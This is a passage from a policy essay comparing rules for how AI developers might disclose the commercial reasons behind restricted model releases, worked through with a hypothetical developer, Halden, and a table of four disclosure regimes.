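In August 2026, Anthropic gave a plausible but uninformative explanation for not releasing a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's staff were using the model heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. Almost any developer could say this about almost any unreleased model, and it doesn't explain why a model so useful to Anthropic was not worth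 selling. Asking for a number, a date or a yes-or-no answer makes such replies harder to give.

The most serious objection is that disclosure could penalise restraint. Suppose only companies that restrict a model have to reveal their commercial reasons. Halden would face headlines about its server shortage, while a competitor that sold an equally dangerous model to everyone would face no questions. Halden's directors might then choose a general release to avoid the scrutiny.

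Applying the rule to every major release would reduce this problem, which better wording can't solve. Halden's candour would stand out less if every developer answered the same commercial questions. A developer that rushes out a model a week after a rival's launch has commercial reasons too. The guest commentary in AI Frontiers argues strongly against restricting open models, but its author would accept, if necessary, a rule that developers document "a considered release decision" that takes account of risks.

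### Disclosing effects instead of motives

A narrower norm would avoid many of these problems. Developers would disclose commercial facts that materially affect who gets a model, on what terms or for how long. These would include capacity limits, exclusive deals, payments for early access and large expected gains or losses. Developers would not have to say which of these facts motivated their decisions.

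Medical journals use a similar approach when they ask researchers to declare that a drug company paid for a study. The researchers don't have to admit that the money influenced them, and readers can decide how much it matters. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, also focuses on effects. He proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering the harms of AI to people who are not investors, such as workers who lose skills by relying on it too much.

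A commercial fact should count as material if it would have restricted access by itself or in combination with other commercial facts. This test is better than asking whether access would have been different without the fact. Suppose Halden feared criminals and was also short of servers, and either reason alone would have led it to limit access to thirty banks. Under the second test, Halden could leave out the shortage, because its fear of criminals would have led to the same limit.

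Under this norm, Anthropic would have had to disclose in April what it had already written about the cost of Mythos in the leaked draft, but not whether cost mattered more than the risk of cyberattacks.

### Four rules applied to one release

Suppose Halden offers its model to thirty banks for six months, at $300,000 a month each, while they repair their systems. 120 banks want the model, but Halden has enough servers for only thirty during the first four months, and enough for all of them after that. Its largest partner has also paid $20 million to keep two competitors out until the general release. The five directors voted for the reasons described earlier.

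For the first four months, the safety restriction costs Halden no sales, because it could not serve more banks anyway. During the last two months, it gives up

90 banks × $300,000 × 2 months = $54 million

The table shows what four disclosure rules would produce, assuming that Halden follows them honestly.

| Rule | What Halden would publish | What readers would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses | The danger, and probably the $54 million | That Halden is giving up money for safety |
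| Commercial effects and constraints | The danger, the server limit and its end date, the exclusive deal, and the money gained and lost | That servers would have limited access for four months, and that two banks are excluded for a fee |
| Full disclosure of motives | All of this, plus each director's reasons | That three directors mainly feared criminals and two had commercial reasons |
| Confidential disclosure | The danger, plus an auditor's or regulator's opinion | Whether the public explanation is fair, but few details |

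If Halden can choose, it has a strong incentive to mention the $54 million and leave out the $20 million. The earlier calculation shows that developers in general have a similar incentive to disclose selectively. If half of them have a commercial reason to exaggerate danger, and readers can't tell which, the average rate of false alarms is 35 per cent and readers should have 72 per cent confidence in an announcement. A developer without such a reason can raise that confidence to 90 per cent by convincingly saying so, while one with such a reason would lower it to 60 per cent by admitting it. Readers might eventually learn to treat silence as an admission, but only if developers seldom lie about having no commercial reason.

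Readers learn much more under the rule on effects and constraints. They can see that the exclusive deal accounts for only two of the ninety excluded banks, and that a shortage can't explain the last two months. Fear of criminals is the only stated reason for making the other 88 banks wait during those months, when Halden could serve them and they would pay. The disclosure therefore embarrasses Halden over the two banks but supports its main safety claim. However, if Halden's main motive were one that involved no server limit or contract to report, such as publicity, the disclosure would not reveal it.

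Full disclosure of motives would also cover publicity, but only if the directors admitted it. Outsiders can check a claimed server limit against later sales, but they have no similar way to check what a director was thinking in March. Directors who must publish their reasons may also be less candid in meetings, which would make the internal records less useful to investigators.

Confidential disclosure has more support in published work. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that regulators in other fields routinely see private business information, for example when inspectors visit drug factories or tax authorities examine accounts. According to the California report, giving sensitive commercial information to a government that can keep it secure is low-risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors review information too sensitive to publish and check that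 companies redact only what they should. An auditor who read Halden's contracts could tell the public that a commercial agreement had affected the choice of banks, without naming the bank that paid.

This works only if the auditor can publish an unwelcome opinion. In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed their editorial independence. But according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Sceptics have also objected to financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, a group that Anthropic had suggested as a possible evaluator, according to Bradley Olson.

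A regulator may not be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US centre for AI safety, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Confidential disclosure also informs only the governments that receive it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing, raising fears in Britain that only the US government would review such models.

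Halden could combine public and confidential disclosure. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes phased disclosure, in which a company reveals more only if its earlier disclosures suggest a problem. Halden might first publish its server limit, the existence of the exclusive deal, and its expected gains and losses, while showing the contract and forecasts to an auditor. If the auditor found that the deal had excluded twenty banks instead of two, Halden would have to publish the relevant terms.
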